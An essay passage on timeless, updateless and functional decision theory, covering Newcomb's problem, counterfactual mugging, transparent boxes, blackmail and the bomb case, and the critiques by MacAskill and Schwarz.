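Under timeless decision theory (TDT), you count only what follows from the result of your reasoning. You ignore what the result reveals about the kind of person you already were, whereas under evidential decision theory (EDT) you treat your act as evidence about everything correlated with it.

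When nothing else in the diagram affects the result node, there are no arrows to cut, so *learning* the result and *setting* it give the same probabilities. Yudkowsky writes in one passage of the 2010 paper that the procedure calculates expected utility "conditional upon" the result, although *Ingredients* clearly describes an intervention. Learning and setting give different probabilities if you don't know which computation you carry out. Learning that *your* computation results in chewing gum would suggest that you have the gene, but setting it to that result would not.

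Yudkowsky's proposal intervenes on a node in a causal diagram, while Dai's conditions on a mathematical statement. Dai noticed this difference and called his version "evidential" and Yudkowsky's "causal". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai uses no causal diagrams and treats the universe as a program that uses your decision procedure as one of its parts. For each possible output, you ask how the whole program would run if your procedure returned it. The consequences include everything that happens wherever the universe uses your procedure or a logically equivalent one. You then choose the output with the best expected consequences. In Dai's later description, you provisionally accept as an axiom that your procedure is equivalent to a certain strategy, and recalculate all your probabilities.

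Dai's version is simpler, and he doesn't have to decide where to draw the arrows. But he needs a way to judge what would follow from a mathematical statement that he can't yet prove or disprove. He called this a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left open how it would work. Yudkowsky needs such judgments too, but he can use the diagram to rule out some connections in advance, such as one from a decision back to a gene.

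## Whether a choice can determine a fact that is already settled

In the timeless diagram of Newcomb's problem, you set the result of your reasoning, and the Predictor's earlier forecast follows from it. Many people find this absurd because they think the past can't depend on what you do next. The dominance argument requires only that your choice doesn't cause what is in the boxes, but it probably owes much of its appeal to this broader intuition.

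### Fixed facts that depend on choices

Yudkowsky replies in the last part of his paper that the future is just as fixed as the past. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that its state at any one time and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens later. Then whether you will pass next month's exam was settled before you were born. Even though the result is fixed, it still depends on what you choose. It would be a mistake to stop studying, because if you pass, studying will be part of the reason.

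He also describes a world whose future really would be independent of people's choices. An alien author writes a novel and makes living people act it out, while hidden machines make sure that events follow the plot. If Hitler refuses to play his part, the machines alter his mind or give another German the same ambitions, and the Second World War begins on schedule. As far as anyone knows, our world has no such machines, so if people had decided differently, later events would have been different too.

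Yudkowsky thinks that people's deliberation is one of the physical processes that produce the future, and that those who worry physics leaves them nothing to decide are picturing themselves outside physics. An airplane consists entirely of atoms that obey physical laws, but aerodynamics is still true and the shape of the wings still matters.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended a similar view in his book *Good and Real* (2006). He treats choosing as a mechanical process of working out what would follow from each act and then doing the best one, which can work in a deterministic world. Drescher also argues that an act can be worth doing for the sake of something it doesn't cause. For example, we can say that the universe had property P a billion years ago if its state then, under the laws of nature, leads to your raising your right hand now. If you want the universe to have had P,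 you only have to raise your hand. Raising it has no effect on anything a billion years ago, but the universe had P if and only if you raise it.

Drescher also suggests practicing Newcomb's problem with play money. Whenever you take only the opaque box, it contains the play million, and whenever you take both boxes, it is empty. Even if you change your mind at the last moment, the Predictor has foreseen it. After enough rounds, you would probably feel that you could decide what was in the box, and it would be odd to expect anything different once the money was real. A two-boxer can reply that the practice rounds only confirm a correlation that nobody disputed, and that you left $1,000 in play money behind each time you took one box.

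### Changing a fact and determining it

An egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight has changed between those times, but its state at eight o'clock is a single fact that never changes. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can change a future fact any more than a past one. When people say they changed their future, only their forecast of it changed. He therefore proposes saying that decisions *determine* outcomes rather than *change* them. He thinks your decision can determine what the Predictor put in the box, even though you can't change it.

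Yudkowsky tests this on Martin Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and the second contains a large number written on paper. You get the million if the number is prime, but you can't check whether it is. The Predictor wrote down a prime only if it expected you to take that box alone. Gardner thought it obvious that you can't turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that you can't change your own decision either, since you will only ever make one. Whether a particular number is prime doesn't depend on you, but which number the Predictor wrote down may depend on how you reason.

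The parallel between past and future removes one objection to one-boxing but doesn't give a reason for it. On this view, a fixed fact may or may not depend on your choice. Your genes, for example, are as fixed as the Predictor's forecast, and Yudkowsky agrees that your decision to chew gum doesn't determine them. Drescher's property P depends on your hand because its definition mentions your hand, whereas whether a box contains a million dollars is an ordinary fact about the box. To connect that fact with your choice, a one-boxer still has to claim that the Predictor's forecast and your decision come from the same computation.

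Past and future also differ in a way that determinism doesn't remove. Suppose some force that the Predictor didn't foresee pushes your hand at the last moment, so that you take only the opaque box. The push changes what you take home but not what is in the box. In Yudkowsky's paper, a causal theorist proposes this as the proper way to test what would happen if you took one box, and predicts that anyone who had been about to take both would find it empty.

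A follower of TDT proposes a different test, which is to take one box just once, out of curiosity. You will find a million dollars, because the Predictor foresees curiosity as well. The tests give different results because the first varies only the movement of your hand, while the second varies the decision behind it. Neither test shows what you would have found if you had decided differently in the round you just played. Yudkowsky admits that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable in this respect, since we only observe the consequences of the act someone performs. He still counts it in TDT's favor that its followers can try the other option and find what they expected.

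He adds that a follower of CDT needs to predict her own choice before she can bet sensibly. Suppose the opaque box has been full in 63 of 100 games, and a third button lets her take both boxes and also stake $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. If she uses 63% as the probability that the box is full, the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so she presses the button. But the Predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes and left the opaque box empty, so she loses the $100. A careful follower of CDT would already know that she will take both boxes, so she could avoid this loss.

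### Whether you might be the simulation

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wanted to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), he argues that a Predictor who is never wrong about your choice must be able to predict almost everything else about you. For example, you could decide to take one box if the names that happen to cross your mind contain an odd number of letters. To foresee that choice, the Predictor would have to know which childhood memories were about to come to you. Aaronson infers that the Predictor must run a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of you. But then you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation. If you are the simulation, the Predictor hasn't filled the box yet, and your choice will cause it to fill the box or leave it empty.

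This gives a follower of CDT an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Let s be your credence that you are the simulation. Suppose that the Predictor fills the box exactly when the simulation takes one box, and that you want the original person to get as much money as possible whether or not you are that person. If you are the simulation, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000. If you are the original, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when

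s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

which means that s is more than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If you think it equally likely that you are the original or the simulation, taking one box is better by $499,500. You don't need to know what the other one will do, because these differences are the same either way.

The argument depends on what the simulation wants. When a reader asked about this, Aaronson answered that the simulated you still aims to maximize the real person's earnings. If the simulation and the real person each cared only about themselves, and the simulation ended as soon as it had chosen, the simulation would gain nothing from either choice. The real person would still gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so under CDT you would take both.

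You also need to be unsure whether you are the original or the simulation. If Yudkowsky's Andy sees green walls and knows that the Predictor never simulated him in a green room, he knows that he is the original. Under CDT he should then take both boxes, but under TDT he should still take only one.

Many Predictors wouldn't need to simulate you. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the Predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, and might do so by looking at a small part of your brain. The same reader joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor would only have to check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. If the Predictor is an old friend who guesses right 60% of the time, you have no reason to suspect that you are a simulation in the friend's mind.

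The argument doesn't give a follower of CDT a reason to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma either. Even if you don't know which copy you are, you get more points by defecting, whatever the other copy does.

### Supposing that a computation had a different result

TDT recommends one-boxing even to someone who knows that they are the original. But applying it requires asking what would follow from each possible result of your computation, and a deterministic computation with fixed inputs has only one. If yours returns "one box", it can no more return "both boxes" than 678 × 987 can equal 669,168.

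Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who deliberates has to imagine impossible worlds, since all but one of the options are impossible from the start and you don't know which ones until you finish thinking. He thinks causal decision theorists are in a worse position, because they imagine worlds they could already see are impossible, such as one where you take one box while an exact simulation of you takes both.

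In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects a similar charge against CDT. He refereed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, for a philosophy journal. Schwarz says that when a two-boxer asks what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision procedure recommends one box and that you follow it. They don't have to imagine that it recommends both and that you take only one anyway. This seems right for many versions of CDT, although the two-boxer still has to hold the Predictor's forecast fixed. If the forecast came from an exact and faultless simulation, they have to suppose that you differ slightly from what the Predictor simulated, or that the simulation went wrong.

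The supposition that TDT needs is harder to make sense of. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) asks what the world would be like if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Since the laws of nature depend on mathematics, MacAskill imagines either a radically different mathematics or a contradiction from which every statement follows. In both cases he pictures a world without atoms or electrons, which doesn't help someone choose between boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps TDT's central idea and relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also bases FDT on this relation. MacAskill notes that Yudkowsky and Soares consider how to define the necessary suppositions an open problem. He thinks that without a definition they have offered a promissory note instead of a theory.

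A natural answer is to treat your result as something you don't know, and ask what you would expect if you learned it. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that this turns the theory back into a kind of EDT. If you learned that your reasoning leads to smoking, you might conclude that you probably have a gene that causes both smoking and illness. Defenders could count your result only as evidence about the results of *other* computations, not about genes. But the post describes a computer program that checks people for a lesion and, when it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Your result would then be evidence about that program's result, so you would give up smoking even though your decision doesn't affect whether you have the lesion.

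### A program that reasons about its own output

Computer programs make the difficulty more precise. One example is a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has a copy of its own code, searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $10 bill, I get $10", and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff.

In ordinary logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the program finds a proof that if it takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5 bill. Since it doesn't take the $10 bill, the statement it proved is true, and the program has taken the wrong bill without making a logical mistake.

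*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a program that avoids this trap by searching in a different order. The program, a version of Dai's updateless decision theory, goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the options. It takes the first option for which the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that choosing it leads to that outcome.

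When choosing between the two bills, the program starts with the best outcome, $10. It first searches for a proof from the axioms that taking the $5 bill gets it $10, and finds none. It then searches for a proof that taking the $10 bill gets it $10, finds an easy one, and takes that bill.

If arithmetic is consistent, a misleading proof can't make the program take the $5 bill instead. The statement "if I take the $5 bill, I get $10" would follow only if the axioms proved that the program doesn't take the $5 bill. But the program would then find the proof of that statement and take the $5 bill, so the axioms would be inconsistent. Soares and Fallenstein credit the general argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

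In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the same program first searches for a way to get 5 points and finds none, because both copies give the same output. It then searches for a way to get 3, proves that cooperating leads to 3 for the same reason, and cooperates. This is an advance on TDT, because nobody has to point out where the copy is or decide where the arrows go in a diagram.

No actual computer could run the program, because there is no general method for finding out whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical algorithm. A more serious limit is that the program can compare only outcomes it can prove. If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, there is no proof that taking one box gets you a million. The program could instead use probabilities conditional on its output, but if it certainly won't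 choose some option, calculating a probability conditional on that option means dividing by zero.

Being good at prediction can also hurt the program. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and the program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the program is an excellent predictor, so they write 9 and expect it to write 1. The program predicts the 9 and does write 1, because any higher number would get it nothing, so the person gets $9 and the program gets $1.

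The method can also fail when it evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose another program always prints "Low", which is worth 1, while "Medium" would be worth 2 and "High" would be worth 3. The axioms prove that this program never prints "Medium", so they also prove that if it prints "Medium", it gets 3. If the search checks "Medium" before "High", it names "Medium" as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to talk about what such a program could have chosen, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent. They conclude that it is unclear whether there is a satisfactory way to reason about such impossible cases.

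Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, discussed this problem in the comments on MacAskill's post. He thinks that logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, answers the complaint that nobody can be coherently uncertain about logic. But its conditional probabilities are still closer in spirit to EDT than to what FDT needs. Demski considers the remaining difficulty so serious that it would seem damning if any rival theory could avoid it. He argued that causal theorists face it too, because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument as too quick.

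### Whether two systems run the same computation

MacAskill's other main objection is that there is often no fact about which physical systems carry out a given computation. We would need to know this even if we knew what would follow from the computation having a different result. His example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't.

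| You type | The ordinary calculator shows | The foreign calculator shows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | 12 | −12 |
| 3 − 8 | −5 | 5 |

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and gives the negative of the answer, which is a different computation. If people in the foreign country write a dash in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, both calculators give the same answers in different notation. MacAskill thinks the machines themselves don't determine which description is correct. Likewise, whether the Predictor's simulation ran your computation would depend on how somebody chose to read its output, and so would the number of boxes you should take.

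One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their parts and results correspond exactly, and that this is enough. If you think "two boxes" while your simulation thinks "deux boîtes", you still know how its choice corresponds to yours. Suppose the simulation ends by lighting a lamp or leaving it dark, and the Predictor fills the box if the lamp lights. The money will be there in the same cases whether you call a lit lamp "one box" or "both boxes". Even if the foreign calculator performs a different computation, the result of 7 + 5 still determines what both machines show. So the calculators alone don't seem to threaten TDT.

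MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. According to most accounts of physical computation, a system runs a program if its physical states can be matched with the program's states in the right way. With enough freedom in the matching, one system runs a great many programs at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match your reasoning about the boxes. To suppose that your reasoning had a different result, you would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, and that difference could matter more than the million dollars.

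Demski replies that a successful account of computation should not have this consequence, but admits that nobody has such an account yet. He thinks we need one anyway if we believe that whether a creature suffers depends on the computations in its brain. He also suggests that these connections could be partly subjective, like the probabilities a person assigns before seeing any evidence, though he grants that less indeterminacy would be better.

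The 2026 post considers the harder case of computations that are similar but not the same. Its author asks whether his brother's reasoning would have come out differently if his own had, and he asks the same about two successive versions of an AI model. The answer can't depend only on how often their choices match, because FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation, and it can't depend on irrelevant similarities, such as whether they make the same jokes. The author concludes that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the Predictor runs an exact simulation of you.

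That conclusion is too strong when the Predictor uses a shortcut that provably matches your reasoning, because one node can represent both results. But it is a fair challenge when the Predictor reads your face or when your fellow prisoner thinks only somewhat as you do, because nobody has said how to measure the connection that is supposed to justify taking one box or cooperating in those cases.

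## The limits of timeless decision theory and the theories that followed it

By the standard of timeless decision theory (TDT), a way of choosing is faulty if it loses systematically and foreseeably. TDT itself has a problem by this standard, even if we grant that your reasoning can determine what someone predicted about you. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, described a case in which followers of TDT lose in this way.

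### A request for $100

In a problem that Nesov called counterfactual mugging, the Predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the Predictor asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the Predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. The Predictor explains all this truthfully, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

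Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

Anyone who could choose a policy in advance would choose to pay. But you already know that the coin landed tails, so paying would cost you $100 and get you nothing. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse.

A follower of TDT also refuses, even though she thinks her reasoning determines the Predictor's forecast. The forecast affects her winnings only if the coin landed heads, which she now gives a probability of zero. She therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. LessWrong's wiki entry on TDT attributes the loss to her updating on what she has seen before she calculates expected utility, so that she misses what her policy would have earned her if the coin had landed heads.

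The older LessWrong entry calls TDT's answer undefined, but Yudkowsky wrote that he had no general theory under which an agent would pay. In his version, the agent is asked for $1,000 and the prize is $1,000,000, so the policy of paying is worth $499,500 on average. He thought the right answer was obviously to pay, because an agent who expected many such problems would rewrite itself to do so. He wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know how the coin had landed, but he couldn't express this formally.

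Refusing is less obviously a mistake than he suggests. According to LessWrong, Nesov pointed out that the slogan about rational agents winning could be taken as a reason *not* to pay. In Newcomb's problem, the person who gives up $1,000 usually goes home with a million, and the hitchhiker who pays the driver is alive to do it. The person who pays the mugger never gets anything in return. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes the benefit as going to other possible selves, in this case the one who would have seen heads. The difficult case is a mugging that happens only once, because if the Predictor came back every week, even a follower of CDT would pay to improve next week's forecast.

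*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises another question, about where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from once you know how the coin landed. On Yudkowsky's own view, a probability describes what somebody knows, and you know that the coin landed tails. If 0.5 still belongs in the formula, it is a weight left over from when you didn't know the result, no longer a degree of belief, and someone who pays has to explain why it should still guide her.

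### Boxes you can see into

If a follower of TDT refuses to pay because she has seen tails, we might expect her to take both boxes when they are transparent and she has seen the million. With a perfect Predictor, the payoffs depend on whether she holds the contents fixed while she considers each option:

| | The contents stay fixed | The contents follow the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
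| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the problem, a follower of TDT uses the right-hand column and takes one box. She has seen that the box is full, but she concludes from her diagram that it would have been empty if her algorithm had returned "both boxes".

This fits the notation in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where Yudkowsky asks what setting a node would lead to, given some evidence. A natural way to answer is to use the evidence to learn about the parts of the diagram that the result doesn't affect, then set the result and recalculate everything that depends on it. The contents of the box can change because they depend on the result, but the coin toss doesn't depend on it and stays tails. A person who reasons this way takes only one of the transparent boxes and pays the driver who rescued her, but refuses to pay the mugger.

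LessWrong's wiki likewise says that TDT solves Parfit's hitchhiker but not counterfactual mugging. Its explanation, that a follower of TDT updates on everything she sees before calculating, is harder to reconcile with those results. If she did that, she would also treat her rescue as fixed and would not pay the driver. So the sources agree more about what TDT recommends than about why, and a reader who takes the wiki's explanation literally will conclude that TDT recommends taking both transparent boxes.

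The Alignment Forum entry adds that TDT doesn't get the best result in every problem of this kind. A version from Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, which Yudkowsky mentions, shows how much the best result can demand. The Predictor puts a million in the second box only if it expects you to take that box alone *whether it looks full or empty*, and it is wrong 1% of the time. These are the average payoffs:

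| If the second box is full, you take | If it is empty, you take | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $10,990 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

The first policy is by far the best. But one in a hundred people who follow it will see an empty box, take it, and leave $1,000 behind in plain view.

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of those who took one box in the ordinary version agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favored taking one box when the boxes are transparent. They were therefore not following EDT, which recommends taking both boxes once you can see the million. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* concludes that a follower of EDT could get the million by committing herself only if she understood the whole situation and had a chance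 to commit before she saw the contents.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this problem by not using observations to rule out possible worlds. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a decision procedure that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The procedure compares how all the worlds relevant to its preferences would go under each possible response to that input, giving each world the weight it had before any observations.

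Dai wrote out counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the agent would pay, it ends up with $0 when asked for the money and $10,100 when it wins the prize, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it keeps its $100 either way. Paying is better by an average of $4,950, as before, and this difference doesn't shrink when the agent learns how the coin landed.

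An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because doing so is part of a good plan. Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the closer its statements are to what happens. Its best response is always the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at the start and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. An ordinary reasoner would get the same numbers by updating.

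In Dai's first version, the procedure chose an output only for the input it had received. His 2010 post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* revised the procedure to choose a complete policy, which lists a response to every possible input. For example, suppose someone copies you and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy presses button A or button B, and each gets $10 only if they press different buttons. A copy who sees 1 and thinks only about what to do on seeing 1 has no reason to prefer either button. But if both copies look for the best complete policy and break ties in the same way, they can settle on "A if I see 1, B if I see 2" and both get the $10.

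UDT keeps TDT's central idea but drops the causal diagram along with the update.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the diagram. In functional decision theory (FDT), as in TDT, you set the result of your computation and see what follows. The difference lies in how you use an observation s. The diagram has a separate result node for each thing you might observe, and you choose the act a with the highest value of

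EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do(result on seeing s = a))

Your observation tells you which node to set, but you don't then discard the worlds in which you would have seen something else.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent, and a Predictor that is right 99% of the time puts a million in the second box if it expects you to take only that box when you see it full. You see the million. If you set "result on seeing a full box" to "one box", there is a 99% chance that the box is full and you take the million. There is a 1% chance that the Predictor erred, in which case you would have seen an empty box and, we can assume, taken both.

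One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

You take one box. The calculation for taking both is strange because it puts nearly all the weight on a world where the box is empty, even though you can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They think you should consider that you might have seen something different if your decision had been different.

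Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which you choose a whole policy, as in Dai's revision, and say that the two versions differ only in some problems with several agents. LessWrong's wiki, however, describes FDT as neutral about updating and as a general framework that covers both TDT and UDT. The formula above fits the paper's account better than the wiki's, because it already gives weight to worlds that the observation rules out. The wiki also reports that Yudkowsky and Soares invited Dai to be a co-author. He declined because he had intended UDT to be much closer to EDT, while their paper extends causal reasoning to the results of computations.

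### Agents who are not copies

Choosing a whole policy solves counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't settle how to deal with other people who are also choosing policies. Yudkowsky listed two problems of this kind that he couldn't solve.

In one problem, from the economist Robin Hanson, ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter apiece. All six members of the new majority get more than before, so the first agreement collapses. No division is stable, because someone must be getting a positive share, and the other nine could vote to take it and split it among themselves. A reader pointed out that game theorists call such cases an empty core and have no good solution to them. Hanson concluded that AI systems could never agree to overturn a constitution they shared with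 humans, because every conspiracy would collapse in the same way. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on that, and wanted a theory that would show what such agents would do.

The other problem is a regress. In a prisoner's dilemma against someone who can predict you, you want to cooperate only if the other player's cooperation depends on yours, because if they would cooperate whatever you did, you would get more by defecting. They want the same, so your choice depends on how theirs depends on yours, and theirs depends on how yours depends on theirs, without end. Two players who reason alike in the same position can avoid this regress by expecting to reach the same conclusion. One reader objected that if we may reason from symmetry in this way, we don't need TDT. Another replied that a player needs some justification for acting on a proof that two computations give the same result, and that TDT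 provides one while CDT does not.

Yudkowsky wrote that timeless decision theory works only when the other agents' decisions depend only on your own choice. In Newcomb's problem this is true by stipulation, and in the twin prisoner's dilemma it follows from symmetry. But symmetry doesn't help when the players have different options or want different things. Suppose two strangers who can predict each other are bargaining over $100. Each would like to have a policy of never accepting less than $90, because it would then be sensible for the other to give in. If both adopt that policy, neither gets anything. Telling them to choose the best policy doesn't settle what they should do, because which policy is best for each depends on which one the other chooses.

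A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a related difficulty. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play one prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If the designers would defect themselves, they seem to have a reason to add an exception that makes their AIs defect too, however cooperative the rest of the code is. The commenter later suggested a rule with no exceptions, to do whatever your creator would have wanted. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

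### Blackmail and the bomb

Even when only one agent has a choice, FDT can require a decision that many people find impossible to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a damaging secret, costing you $1,000,000, unless you send her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse to pay even if the program is already running.

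Under CDT and EDT you pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she targets people who reason that way. Under FDT you compare policies. If you would pay, she always blackmails you, and you lose $1,000. If you would refuse, she blackmails you only by mistake. If the probability of that mistake is e, refusing costs you e × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000 when e is below 0.1%. In that case you refuse, even with the letter in your hand, when you know that she has made a mistake and that your secret is about to come out.

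MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an extreme example of this. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if it expected you to take the right one. It makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor tells you that it expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict you again and your reputation doesn't matter.

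Under CDT and EDT you pay $100 and live. Under FDT you compare paying $100 for certain with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Unless you would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death, the better policy under FDT is to take the left box, even though you can see the bomb.

A defender can say that out of a trillion trillion people with this policy, only about one will see a bomb, and the rest will save $100. People accept far greater risks to save less, and before the prediction, a follower of CDT would gladly commit to the same policy. On this view, MacAskill is judging a good policy by the one case in which it turns out badly. We don't usually judge policies that way. For example, we don't call someone foolish for never buying lottery tickets just because one of the tickets would have won.

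The comparison ignores a difference in what the two people know. The person who refuses the ticket doesn't know that it would win, while the person in front of the boxes knows exactly what will happen if she takes the left one, which is why the case is so forceful. Everyone agrees that it would have been good to have the policy, but she is asking what to do now that the predictor has made its mistake.

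A defender could also use Aaronson's argument that you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking the left box would keep the bomb away from the real person. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't depend on this argument. They say you should follow the better policy even if it goes badly in the world you observe.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz calls FDT's advice in cases like these insane, and *On Functional Decision Theory* shows why with a cheaper form of blackmail. You can avoid ruin by paying $1, once, to a blackmailer who predicts people extremely well but not perfectly. You know that you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse if her error rate is low enough (below one in a million, if ruin costs a million dollars). The argument for refusing is that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you *are* being blackmailed, and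 that not being blackmailed isn't one of your options.

Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He mainly disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. If we compare people who are already facing the blackmailer, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT lose everything. If we also count how often each kind of person is blackmailed, followers of FDT do better. He says an engineer could use this second comparison to choose which kind of agent to build, but it doesn't show which act is rational for the agent. Parfit had earlier drawn the same distinction between a beneficial disposition and a rational act, and Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles earlier proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher that base choice on dispositions.

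A reader named artifax answered that if the blackmailer is perfect, a follower of FDT never hears from her, so the loss is impossible. If she is imperfect, the loss is rare, and FDT is still better on average. Schwarz replied that he meant the imperfect case and agreed about the average, but he doesn't think the average success of a population of selfish agents is the right test. He prefers to compare the theories' results across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, though he concedes that he can't prove this test is better.

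Another defender, dxu, argued on LessWrong that Schwarz assumes the person being blackmailed is real. dxu's view is that you might be only a hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering, and that whether you are real depends on whether you would pay. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. This seems right, though dxu may mean that a blackmailer might be simulating you, which is Aaronson's argument again, or only that your policy affects how often people blackmail you, which Schwarz has already accepted.

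Schwarz also objects that we normally evaluate an act by imagining that we perform it, but refusing looks good under FDT mainly because of worlds in which no letter arrives, and in those worlds you never refuse anything. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is covered by a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives a rule of maximizing expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires that supposing an act means supposing that it happens.

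Two further cases concern how well people who follow FDT fare. In Procreation, having a child would make your life miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if you follow FDT, you have the child. Someone in the same position who follows CDT doesn't, and has a much better life. Artifax objected that the story needs an endless line of fathers who all reasoned this way, but Schwarz again meant the imperfect version, in which your father only probably reasoned as you do.

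A better answer for defenders is that Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only when the outcome depends on the agent's own behavior in the problem at hand, and whether your father had a child was his behavior, not yours. But defenders then have to explain why the copy's choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma is different. The answer must be that the copy runs your computation, while your father only resembled you. That brings back the objection in the 2026 post on Bentham's Bulldog that nobody has said how similar two computations have to be.

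The other case is Newcomb's Revenge, which Schwarz described in a later post. It uses the same boxes as Newcomb's problem, but a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if you would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem, so people disposed to two-box get rich. Schwarz thinks this is no more far-fetched than the original, so we can't say which disposition is better without knowing which problem you are more likely to face. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because they punish people for what they would do in a different problem, and followers of any theory could be punished that way.

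It is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it doesn't fully protect someone who follows one. An updateless agent gives weight to every situation it might have been in. Suppose there might also be a being who gives $10,000 to everyone who would refuse to pay the $100 in Nesov's problem. If that being is more than 0.495 times as likely as the mugger, a policy of paying earns less on average than a policy of refusing. An ordinary reasoner could ignore this being once the mugger arrived, but an updateless agent can't. What it should do depends on how likely it considered each of them before it had seen anything, and it is hard to say what those probabilities should be.

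To make an agent successful, Schwarz would instead have it follow CDT but care about other people. If you valued your copy's points as much as your own, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma would be 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. Cooperating would then be better whatever the copy did. Similarly, blackmailers would leave alone someone too proud to pay them. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. His proposal may be good advice for an engineer, and it may explain why people evolved to be loyal and vengeful, but it doesn't tell someone who cares only about their own points what to do against a copy.

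### Taking one box without timeless reasoning

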